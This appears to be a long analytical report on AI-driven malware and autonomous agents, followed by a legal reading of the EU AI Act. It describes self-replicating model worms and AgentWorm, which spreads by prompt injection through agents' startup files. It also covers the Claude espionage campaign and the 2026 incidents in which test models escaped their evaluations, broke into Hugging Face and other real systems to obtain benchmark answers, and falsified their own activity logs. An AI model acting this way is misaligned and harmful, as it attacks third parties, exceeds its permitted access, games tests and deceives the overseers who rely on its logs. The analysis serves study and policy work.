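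Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. They also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs and told them to spread. According to Nolan, he called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and argued that it still had not shown what the headline claimed. Kurtzer is right that nobody has yet shown a small model spreading itself from one cheap device to another. But the headline was a forecast, and his objection does not address the strongest evidence for it, which is how quickly small models have improved.

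### A worm inside other people's agents

The Toronto worm brings its own agent to the victim's machine, whereas AgentWorm uses one that the victim already has. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (*AgentWorm*, 2026) built it to attack OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. People run OpenClaw on their own computers and let it read messages, use files and run commands for them. Their agents also share chat channels with other people's agents.

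AgentWorm consists of instructions in ordinary language. An agent comes across them in a channel and saves them in a file that it reads every time it starts. From then on, it carries out the attacker's task and passes the instructions to other agents it interacts with. The attacker only needs to be able to post a message or publish an add-on for the platform, and doesn't need a password or access to the computer.

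The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials with five models. It worked best through add-ons from OpenClaw's public marketplace, where it succeeded 82 per cent of the time. The infection passed through as many as five agents in a row, but it often stopped spreading when one agent had to repeat the instructions to the next, because the model changed the wording slightly each time. An adapted version had similar infection rates on Hermes Agent, a platform with separate code, so the weakness is not just a programming error in OpenClaw.

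Compared ability by ability, AgentWorm is closer to WannaCry than to the Toronto worm:

| Ability | WannaCry | Toronto worm | Replication study | Small-device test | AgentWorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | Fixed in code | Model, within fixed phases | Model | Model | Victim's agent, following the attacker's text |
| Target | Found by the worm | Found by the worm | Set by researchers | Found among eight machines | Any agent it meets |
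| Method of entry | Fixed in code | Devised by the model | Devised by the model | None needed | Fixed in text |
| Computing power | Any infected machine | Captured GPUs, tested separately | Captured GPUs | Separate server | Victim's agent |
| Continues without operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The attacker decides in advance how AgentWorm gets in and spreads, as WannaCry's author did, but the victim's own language model is involved at every stage. As with QUIETVAULT, an AI company that supplies the model sees only a legitimate customer's requests.

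AgentWorm is malware only if instructions in English count as software. They probably should, because an agent that can run commands will act on them much as a computer acts on a program. But an investigator searching an infected machine for a malicious program would find only a legitimate agent and a few extra paragraphs in its settings. It would be strange to call the agent itself malware, since its owner installed it on purpose and may still use it for work.

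How far such a worm can spread depends partly on which models people use. Zhang and colleagues found large differences between the five they tested. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of self-spreading instructions among agents, found that stronger Claude models tended to treat these instructions as harmful even without a warning. Isolating the agent's commands from the rest of the computer works better than relying on the model's judgement. OpenClaw has an option to do this, and it stopped AgentWorm completely, but none of the public configurations Zhang and colleagues examined had it switched on.

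### Whether ordinary defences are enough

Many security experts think these experiments mostly confirm risks they already knew about. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems", and Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, found experts divided over whether the Toronto worm was a reason to panic. The Toronto study gives the sceptics some support, because the worm broke in through known flaws, poor settings and weak passwords. It took about five days to reach half of an undefended network, longer than WannaCry took to spread around the world. It would have had far fewer ways to spread in a company that installed updates promptly and divided its network into segments, so that one infected machine could reach only a few others.

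Guan and colleagues recommend the same measures. They describe their undivided network as a worst case and accept that the worm's slowness gives defenders time to respond. But they disagree about how much patching can achieve. One update closed the hole WannaCry used to get in, but a worm that devises its own methods can look for another. Some of the weaknesses the researchers' worm used, such as default passwords, have no patch. The worm can also start using a new flaw soon after its details are published, while many companies take weeks to install an update. The researchers expect the worm to get faster, since models are becoming faster and cheaper to run.

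Another objection is that models are too big to move unnoticed. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. The largest Qwen model in the replication study took up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine on machines that run AI. They add that a new copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

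The size of the model is a stronger objection to the replication study than to the Toronto worm, because in the replication study every infected machine needs the whole model. In the Toronto design, only machines with GPUs need it. Copies on the other machines, which were 28 of the 33, would send requests to a captured GPU elsewhere on the network. If segmentation blocked those requests, these copies could not plan anything, even on machines they already controlled. Nobody has published a test of the worm on a segmented or actively defended network, so how much these measures would slow it is unknown.

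## Purpose and control: agents that break in without being malware

A program is malware because of its purpose and an agent because of how it works, so the Toronto worm can be both. WannaCry was malware but not an agent, while a coding agent that fixes bugs is not malware.

Official definitions of malware and related terms usually mention intention, but they differ on what someone must intend. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, which collects US government definitions, describes malicious logic as something "intentionally included or inserted in a system for a harmful purpose". Its entry for malicious code is broader and covers code "intended to perform an unauthorized function" that damages a system's security. Welchia, the worm that installed Microsoft's updates without permission, fits the broader definition better, since its author apparently meant to help. *SoK* (2025),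 a review of malware taxonomies, argues that if a person or an AI deploys harmful code without intent, the code is not malware.

Definitions of agents, whether based on parts or behaviour, leave out purpose, so a system that pays invoices and one that steals them would both qualify as agents.

The purpose of ordinary malware is usually clear. WannaCry's developers built and released it to encrypt files, and it did. With a general-purpose agent, what the developer built it for, what the user wants and what the agent does may all differ. Two intrusions show how this happens. In one, attackers directed an agent that its developer had built for programming, while the other happened without anyone having hostile aims.

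### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and investigated for ten days. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, a handful of which were breached. The attackers built a harness around Claude Code that divided each operation into tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. They also misled Claude by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

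People chose all the targets. They also decided when Claude could move from examining a network to breaking into it, whether it could use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates in its shorter summary that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In another, Claude spent two to six hours working through a stolen database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes checking the results.

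Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90 per cent covers only tactical work. Anthropic based it on the speed and number of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not publish a calculation. In the two examples, the person accounted for at most about a seventh of the time, which is roughly consistent with the estimate, although an hour of a model's time is hardly equivalent to an hour of a person's.

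Several academics doubted the figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model" in which people directed an AI, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She thought existing automation could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks themselves trivial and was more worried that an AI had largely coordinated them.

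Anthropic's own report gives two reasons for caution. First, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Second, Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. If the attackers also did research or tested passwords elsewhere, the AI's real share of the work was lower than reported. The day after publishing its summary, the company also had to correct a claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, when it had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

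Other critics objected that outsiders could check almost none of it. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic had not named any of the hacking tools involved, and quoted security specialists who wanted the technical details that would let other companies look for the same attackers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was releasing open-weight models. The complaint about missing evidence is fair, and the 80 to 90 per cent figure should be read as Anthropic's own estimate.

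But the classification does not depend on the figure. Even if Claude did only half of the work, it was still choosing steps in response to what it found, and people were still deciding whom to attack. The share of the work is also a poor measure of control, because someone who approves each break-in may do very little work and still could prevent them all.

It is harder to say whether the campaign involved malware. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, although Claude also wrote some attack code. Claude Code is not malware, because Anthropic built it for programming and most customers use it that way. But the attackers built their harness to act on other people's computers against the owners' interests, which would make it malware in the broad sense. Under the US glossary's definition, however, malware is a program that someone inserts into a system, and there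 is no sign that the attackers put the harness on a victim's machine. The agent therefore combined a legitimate model with a hostile harness, and an investigator would probably not have found either one on a victim's systems.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) treated the break-in as the work of an unknown attacker. The company did not know which model was involved, and suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. It informed law enforcement.

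Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can exploit software flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the benchmark's solutions.

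Hugging Face later published a detailed reconstruction, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. It covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute. The models took control of some servers, collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of machines. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test or a similar one. They also read technical records of users' search queries. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models, datasets or software. OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other online services, after the accounts' login details had been publicly exposed.

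About 1,200 agents had found a message board inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Early accounts had described a single agent. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour, and they published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, Fortune (2026) reports. They had access to only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident, so their analysis is better evidence of what the models did than of whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner.

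OpenAI did not immediately recognise that its own models were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI was also affected, according to a chronology by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI's security team had found suspicious activity on its own network, but it did not connect this activity to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after the last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion.

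The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) correctly states, "No human directed the attack." However, people at OpenAI had instructed the models to attack something, intending the targets to be the ones in the test. The models turned the permitted goal of solving the test into the harmful goal of breaking into a company that might have the answers.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI likewise described the models as focused on the test and not malicious. But METR's investigators found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. Harming Hugging Face may not have been the models' goal, but they took thousands of steps towards something that the owner of the computers had not allowed, so the intrusion was not an accident like a software crash.

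The security expert Bruce Schneier asked how this differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped, and why nobody was charging OpenAI under the same law. One difference is that Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, although he did not expect it to do so much damage. An appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage. No one has shown that OpenAI's staff intended either. A prosecutor might argue that they were reckless, but that is a different accusation. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, although state officials said the intrusion did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

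If malware requires a person's intent, as *SoK* argues, the OpenAI agents were not malware, and neither was the code they installed to keep control of Hugging Face's servers. The same code would have been malware if a criminal's agent had installed it. This is a serious weakness in the definition, because a victim often cannot find out who was responsible until much later. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face had thousands of the intruder's commands but could not have known whether any person intended the attack. It responded as it would have to a criminal, which was the only sensible choice.

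### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incidents were in April, before the attack on Hugging Face. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

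In each case, Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional target and had wrongly told it that it had no internet access. The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic thinks newer models may behave better than older ones, but accepts that three isolated incidents cannot establish this.

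The Mythos 5 incident makes the boundary particularly hard to draw. The model published a harmful software package on a public website. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, whose credentials it stole. Anthropic calls the package malware, and most security analysts would surely agree. So an agent that was not itself malware produced malware, apparently believing that the victims were imaginary. Anthropic found no evidence in any of the runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own.

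Meta's case became public in early August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a security test and compromised an outside organisation, which Meta did not name, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta said the model had behaved much as other companies' models had (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Irregular, an outside testing company, was involved in both the Meta incident and the three at Anthropic, so the four incidents are not entirely independent evidence of how often models do this. All of these intrusions came from tests of hacking ability, so they are weak evidence that an agent with an ordinary office task would do the same.

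### One line or several

These cases differ from one another, and from the malware in earlier sections, on three questions. The last column of the table shows whether a person or company could stop the attack everywhere at once. It doesn't count disconnecting a single infected machine, because the machine's owner can always do that.

| Case | Does a model decide at run time? | Who set the harmful goal? | Can anyone stop it? |
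|---|---|---|---|
| Polymorphic virus | No | Its author | No, defenders have to remove each copy |
| LAMEHUG | Barely: it writes commands for fixed tasks | The attackers | Yes, the company hosting the model can cut off access |
| PromptLock | Partly: it picks files and a form of attack within fixed phases | Its designers, as an experiment | Yes, whoever controls the computer running the model |
| Adaptive worm (Toronto) | Yes, within fixed phases | Its designers, as an experiment | Not as designed, once it runs on captured machines |
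| Espionage campaign | Yes, with human approval at critical points | The attackers | Yes, the attackers or Anthropic |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes | No person; the models adopted it to pass a test | Yes, OpenAI, once it knew |

No single line separates malware from autonomous agents, because the order of the cases changes substantially from column to column. The polymorphic virus uses no AI, yet it is as hard to recall as the Toronto worm, which uses a great deal. The espionage campaign and the Hugging Face intrusion both used commercial models that made most of the decisions, but only the espionage campaign had people behind it who wanted to break in.

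The table's three questions shouldn't be merged into a single measure of autonomy, because "autonomous" describes the Toronto worm and the OpenAI agents for nearly opposite reasons. People gave the worm its goal, but its design leaves nobody in a position to switch it off. OpenAI could have shut its agents down at any time, because they depended on models running on its own computers. They count as autonomous because they attacked Hugging Face without anyone giving them that goal. A definition that uses only one of the three questions will group some very different cases together.

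The answers in the last column also need qualifying. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign and was able to stop it by banning the accounts. OpenAI had at least as much power over its agents but did not know what they were doing, so in practice the victim had to stop them. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised the developers had not been monitoring such tests in real time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the worm might outlast its original operator, but that ordinary defences could still halt its spread.

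No case in the table combines a harmful goal that no person set with an attack that nobody can switch off. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models pursued a harmful goal that no person had set, but as far as the published accounts show, they did not copy themselves out of the company's control. The Toronto worm and the replication experiments suggest that an attack nobody can switch off is becoming technically possible, though the worm's designers told it to spread.

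## What counts as an "AI system" under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules can apply to AI systems but not to other software, however dangerous. Most malware that uses a language model probably counts as an AI system, but this creates almost no duties for the person who wrote it.

The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) closely follows one from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under both, an AI system is machine-based and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The OECD adds in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in their autonomy and adaptiveness. The EU moved these two properties into the definition itself, which raises the question of whether a system must have both.

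The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the Act's definition into seven elements. The European Commission published a draft in February and adopted the final text in July. The guidelines are the best available evidence of how officials will read the Act, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means.

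### The seven elements

Every program is machine-based, since it runs on a computer. An AI system's outputs must also be able to influence physical or virtual environments, and the Commission counts data flows and other software as virtual environments. Malware that steals or encrypts files clearly meets this condition. The definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. According to the guidelines, a recommendation becomes a decision if the system applies it automatically. The commands that a language model writes for LAMEHUG are content, and arguably also decisions, because LAMEHUG runs them unchecked.

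The requirement that a system be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system meets it if someone supplies an input and the system produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Both a chatbot that waits for each question and the Toronto worm, which ran for a week without instructions, meet this requirement.

Under the Act, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so adaptiveness is optional. The Act also uses the term more narrowly than security researchers do. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, limits it to self-learning that changes a system's behaviour during use. Simile, the virus that rewrote its whole body with each copy, did not learn, and neither did LAMEHUG's model, whose parameters stayed the same throughout. The Toronto worm is a harder case because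 it recorded failed attacks and tried something different, but it can be an AI system whether or not that counts as self-learning.

An AI system must have objectives, which can be explicit or implicit. The European Commission accepts that implicit objectives can arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its environment. A system can therefore meet the definition while pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The Commission distinguishes these internal objectives from a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider intends and describes in instructions and advertising. Many of the Act's duties depend on the intended purpose, so they are poorly suited to cases where a system does something its provider never intended.

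The guidelines call inference an "indispensable condition" for an AI system, and it is the main thing that separates AI systems from ordinary software. Recital 12 contrasts it with software that follows rules defined solely by people. The Commission recognises two groups of techniques that enable a system to infer. One is machine learning, in which a system learns from data, as a spam filter does from emails that people have labelled. The other consists of logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which a system reasons from facts and rules that experts have written down, as early programs for medical diagnosis did. An AI system therefore does not have to involve machine learning.

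### Software that the guidelines leave out

The guidelines describe four kinds of software that fall outside the definition even though some of them can infer in a narrow way:

- programs that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation
- basic data processing, such as a database that finds last month's customers
- classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb like those a traditional chess program uses to evaluate positions
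- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's

The Commission excludes some software that uses machine learning, either because it does little more than process data or because a basic statistical rule would perform as well. Long-established use is one sign that a method belongs in this group.

The resulting boundary is not very clear. The guidelines exclude the traditional chess program, although it works by searching through possible moves and they elsewhere list search among the techniques that make a system AI. They include an old medical expert system, although people wrote all its rules. The law firm Reed Smith complained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* that the guidelines do not help organisations assess their own situation with legal certainty.

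This uncertainty could affect attack software that plans without a language model. A program that works out a route through a network by reasoning from a hand-written list of known weaknesses might be a knowledge-based AI system or a classical heuristic, depending on which passage of the guidelines one applies. A program that uses a large language model does not raise this difficulty, because such a model is clearly not a simple statistical rule.

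### Which malware meets the definition

| Program | AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Polymorphic virus | No | A person wrote all the rules by which it changes |
| AI-assisted malware | No | A model wrote the code, but the finished code infers nothing |
| DeepLocker | Yes | A neural network decides whether to attack |
| LAMEHUG | Yes, if the remote model is part of the system | A model generates the commands |
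| PromptLock | Yes, if the remote model is part of the system | A model selects files and a form of attack, and writes the scripts |
| Adaptive worm (Toronto) | Yes | A model plans each attack |

The definition requires an AI system itself to infer, and a finished malicious script with fixed instructions does not, even if a language model wrote it. A lawyer might still argue that such AI-assisted malware is an AI system. Natural persons did not define all its rules, so recital 12's description of traditional software does not quite fit, and the guidelines take a system's whole life into account, including the phase in which someone builds it. A court would almost certainly reject this argument, which would also turn a large share of the world's new software into AI systems, since programmers now routinely use AI to write code.

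DeepLocker qualifies as an AI system because of a single decision. Simile does not qualify, although it rewrote itself completely. The definition also has no degrees, so LAMEHUG, whose model filled in a few Windows commands, is as much an AI system as the Toronto worm, whose model worked out how to break into each machine. Anyone who wanted to regulate the worm more strictly would need a basis in another part of the Act.

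### When the model is on another computer

LAMEHUG's files on a victim's machine contained no AI. On its own, the program follows rules that a person wrote, like traditional software. If Hugging Face had cut off its access, the program would have inferred nothing.

The model is not an AI system by itself either, because under the Act's recitals a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become part of one. So LAMEHUG meets the definition only if one counts its two halves together.

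There are good reasons to count the remote model as part of the AI system. The Commission's account of "machine-based" includes networking devices among the hardware of an AI system, and the definition does not require the parts to be in one place or to have one owner. Much legitimate AI, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot, also relies on a remote model, so the Act would miss a large part of the AI industry if such models did not count. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's opening chapter as amended in July 2026, also defines a "downstream provider" as someone who builds an AI system around a model, whether the model is their own or another company supplies it under a contract.

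LAMEHUG's operators probably used stolen credentials, in which case they had no valid contract with Hugging Face and would not fit the definition of a downstream provider. This makes little legal difference, because the general definition of a provider does not mention contracts, but it does show that the drafters were thinking of companies that buy access to a model openly.

The Toronto worm also makes it hard to say where one AI system ends and another begins, because copies on weak machines were designed to send their requests to a model on a captured GPU elsewhere in the network. The whole infection could count as a single AI system spread over many people's computers, or each copy could count as a separate system together with the model it uses. AgentWorm, by contrast, adds no new AI systems as it spreads, because it consists only of text that OpenClaw agents read and follow. The text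 itself performs no inference, and each infected agent was already an AI system before the attack.

The practical difficulty for investigators is getting evidence. A file from the victim's machine may show that a program was designed to call a model, but whoever ran the model has the proof that it returned a response and what the response contained.

### Providers and deployers

The Act's duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under the provider's own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority.

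Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Some ransomware developers rent their software to other criminals for a share of the ransoms. Nothing in the definition excludes illegal businesses, so a developer who rented LLM-driven ransomware to criminals in the EU would arguably be placing it on the market. An advertisement on a criminal forum might not be enough, because RTR, Austria's telecommunications and broadcasting regulator, says that a website does not make a product available in the EU just because people there can open it. RTR says the languages, delivery areas and payment methods offered also matter.

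Putting a system into service includes using it oneself in the EU for its intended purpose. Someone who writes ransomware and uses it there without selling it can therefore be both its provider and its deployer. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that one person can have both roles. The Act exempts deployers who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity, but the Commission considers that crime can never be purely personal, even if the criminal makes no money from it.

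The Act can also cover criminals outside the EU if their system's output is used inside the EU. Ransomware that runs a model-written command on a computer in Germany seems to meet this condition.

These roles are harder to assign when an attacker has taken over an agent. The European Commission interprets "authority" as responsibility for both the decision to deploy a system and how it is used. The owner of an infected OpenClaw agent decided to deploy it, but the attacker now controls much of what it does, so it is unclear which of them is the deployer.

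### High-risk systems and prohibited practices

The Act can apply to a ransomware author, but it requires very little of one. The European Commission acknowledges that the vast majority of AI systems face no regulatory requirements under the Act. Its demanding requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk and to a short list of prohibited practices.

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are part of products that already need safety checks, such as lifts or medical devices. The other high-risk systems are intended for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entry on critical infrastructure covers AI that helps keep a power or water supply safe, but not AI intended to shut one down. These rules usually classify a program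 that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not ransomware that attacks a hospital.

According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. None of the eight areas is about cybercrime, so adding malware in general would probably require the EU's legislators to change the Act. In any case, the high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) reports.

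Article 5 prohibits certain practices, with fines of up to €35 million, or more for large companies. The original list includes social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet. The ban most relevant to malware is on AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It might apply to an AI system that tricks employees into giving up their passwords. It does not fit ransomware well, because victims usually pay under threat and know what has happened to their files.

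The same amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. A provider breaks them by supplying a system intended to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for that purpose.

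One member state suggested that the European Commission consider prohibiting AI systems meant to create or spread malware, if the malware could damage critical infrastructure, break into databases or threaten fundamental rights. The Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover these risks sufficiently, but it marked the issue for further monitoring. Most member states saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, partly because the authorities had hardly begun to enforce it.

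The Commission's answer is reasonable as far as criminals are concerned. A 2013 EU directive already requires member states to punish people who break into computers, damage data or supply programs designed for these crimes. A fine under product law is unlikely to deter someone willing to risk prison.

A ban modelled on the new rules for intimate images would mainly affect AI companies. The provider of a programming model would have to show that its safeguards reliably prevented the model from producing malware. This would be hard because many steps in an attack look like ordinary programming on their own, as the PromptLock tests showed.

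### Defence, national security and research

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who uses them. LAMEHUG's known targets were in Ukraine, outside the EU, so the Act would not have applied even without this exclusion. If APT28, the suspected Russian state group, used it against a government in the EU, the group could claim the exclusion, because the wording is not limited to the security of EU member states. A court might reject this claim. The European Commission relies on a judgment that defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state, and that definition hardly covers an attack on another state. The exclusion would no longer apply if the group also used the tool for ordinary extortion.

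Csernatoni and Pawlak consider this exclusion important because some of the most consequential autonomous cyber capabilities may emerge in military and intelligence work. If they do, the EU's main AI law would have little effect on the most advanced technology.

Another exclusion covers AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. PromptLock and the Toronto worm both seem to qualify, so the Act would not apply to the researchers' use of them, even though they show more clearly than any criminal program what LLM-driven malware can do. A criminal who obtained a copy of either could not rely on the same exclusion.

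The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market. This matters for OpenAI's unreleased model, which attacked Hugging Face during a test. The Act does apply to "testing in real-world conditions", but the definition describes a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI meant its models to stay inside the test environment. On a literal reading, the exclusion may also cover a test that reaches the real world by accident, even though it can do the same harm as a deliberate one. The exclusion would not cover a model that was already on the market.

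### The duties that remain

A ransomware author who uses AI against victims in the EU, and cannot claim any exclusion, has at most two duties likely to matter. One is in Article 4, which requires providers and deployers to support AI literacy, including awareness of AI's opportunities and risks, among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. In a criminal group, this would include accomplices. Parliament and the Council weakened the duty in 2026, and it no longer requires anyone to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

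The other duty is in Article 50, which requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output as artificially generated, in a machine-readable form. This duty has applied since August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary of the changes by the law firm Cobalt. PromptLock's models write the ransom note, so Article 50 would apparently require a criminal who put a similar program into service to mark its note as AI-generated.

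Neither duty would protect a victim, and ransomware authors are unlikely to comply with either. Classifying malware as an AI system therefore changes almost nothing for the people behind it. The Act can affect them more through the companies that develop the models they use.

### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other people's systems. Its duties fall on the model's developer, which for LAMEHUG would be Alibaba, whose Qwen model wrote the commands, and not the group that used it. All developers of such models have some duties, such as having a copyright policy. Those whose models pose a systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

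The systemic risks listed in Recital 110 include offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and models that copy themselves. So the EU foresaw the main abilities on which the Toronto worm and the replication experiments depend. A recital helps courts interpret the law but does not create duties by itself. The Act's duties on systemic risk apply only to models that it classifies as having such risk.

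This classification depends on "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. A model that could copy itself in 2026 could still do so in 2028, but by then it might be too far behind the best models to meet the standard. A rising standard makes sense for a law about the newest risks, but less so for self-replication, because the danger may increase as smaller and cheaper models gain the ability.

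Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to calculate the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

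LAMEHUG's model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, has about 32.5 billion parameters. Alibaba trained the general-purpose model on which it is based on about 18 trillion tokens, and then trained the programming version on about 5.5 trillion more, for a total of 23.5 trillion:

6 × (32.5 × 10⁹) × (23.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁴

This is a little under half of the threshold. The estimate leaves out some later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, but that would normally have added far too little to double the total. The Act therefore does not presume that the model poses a systemic risk, even though Russian state hackers apparently used it in a real attack. This may be reasonable, because LAMEHUG needed only simple Windows commands, which many smaller models could have written.

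Qwen3.6-27B is a more troubling case because it copied itself from server to server in the Palisade Research experiment. With 27 billion parameters, it would pass the threshold only if Alibaba had trained it on more than about 62 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its earlier Qwen3 models. Unless the company used far more data for this one, the presumption does not cover a model that has demonstrated one of the risks in recital 110.

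The threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Officials can therefore respond to a small model with a dangerous specialised ability, but they would have to find out about the ability first. If the developer had already published the model's parameters, new duties would not remove the copies people had downloaded.

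The threshold works better for malware that uses the leading commercial models. PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY both depended on Google's Gemini, and the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude. The rules on systemic risk were written mainly for the developers of such models, who can also close an attacker's account. An attacker who wants to avoid both the rules and the risk of losing access has a reason to choose a smaller open-weight model.

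### Whether a product law is the right tool

Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that Europe's problem is how poorly its rules fit, not how many it has. They say the EU's framework for AI and cybersecurity was built for "human operators and static software". They most sharply criticise the EU's system for certifying the security of digital products, which checks a product before it goes on sale. This works if the product behaves the same way every time. But an agent's behaviour depends on context and changes when it gains new tools, so an agent that passes today may be less safe in another environment next month.

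They object that the AI Act has no separate category for agents, excludes military and national security uses, and relies too heavily on model developers. They want the organisations that deploy agents to take more responsibility, including monitoring each agent while it runs, limiting what it can do, recording its actions and having a way to suspend it if its behaviour changes.

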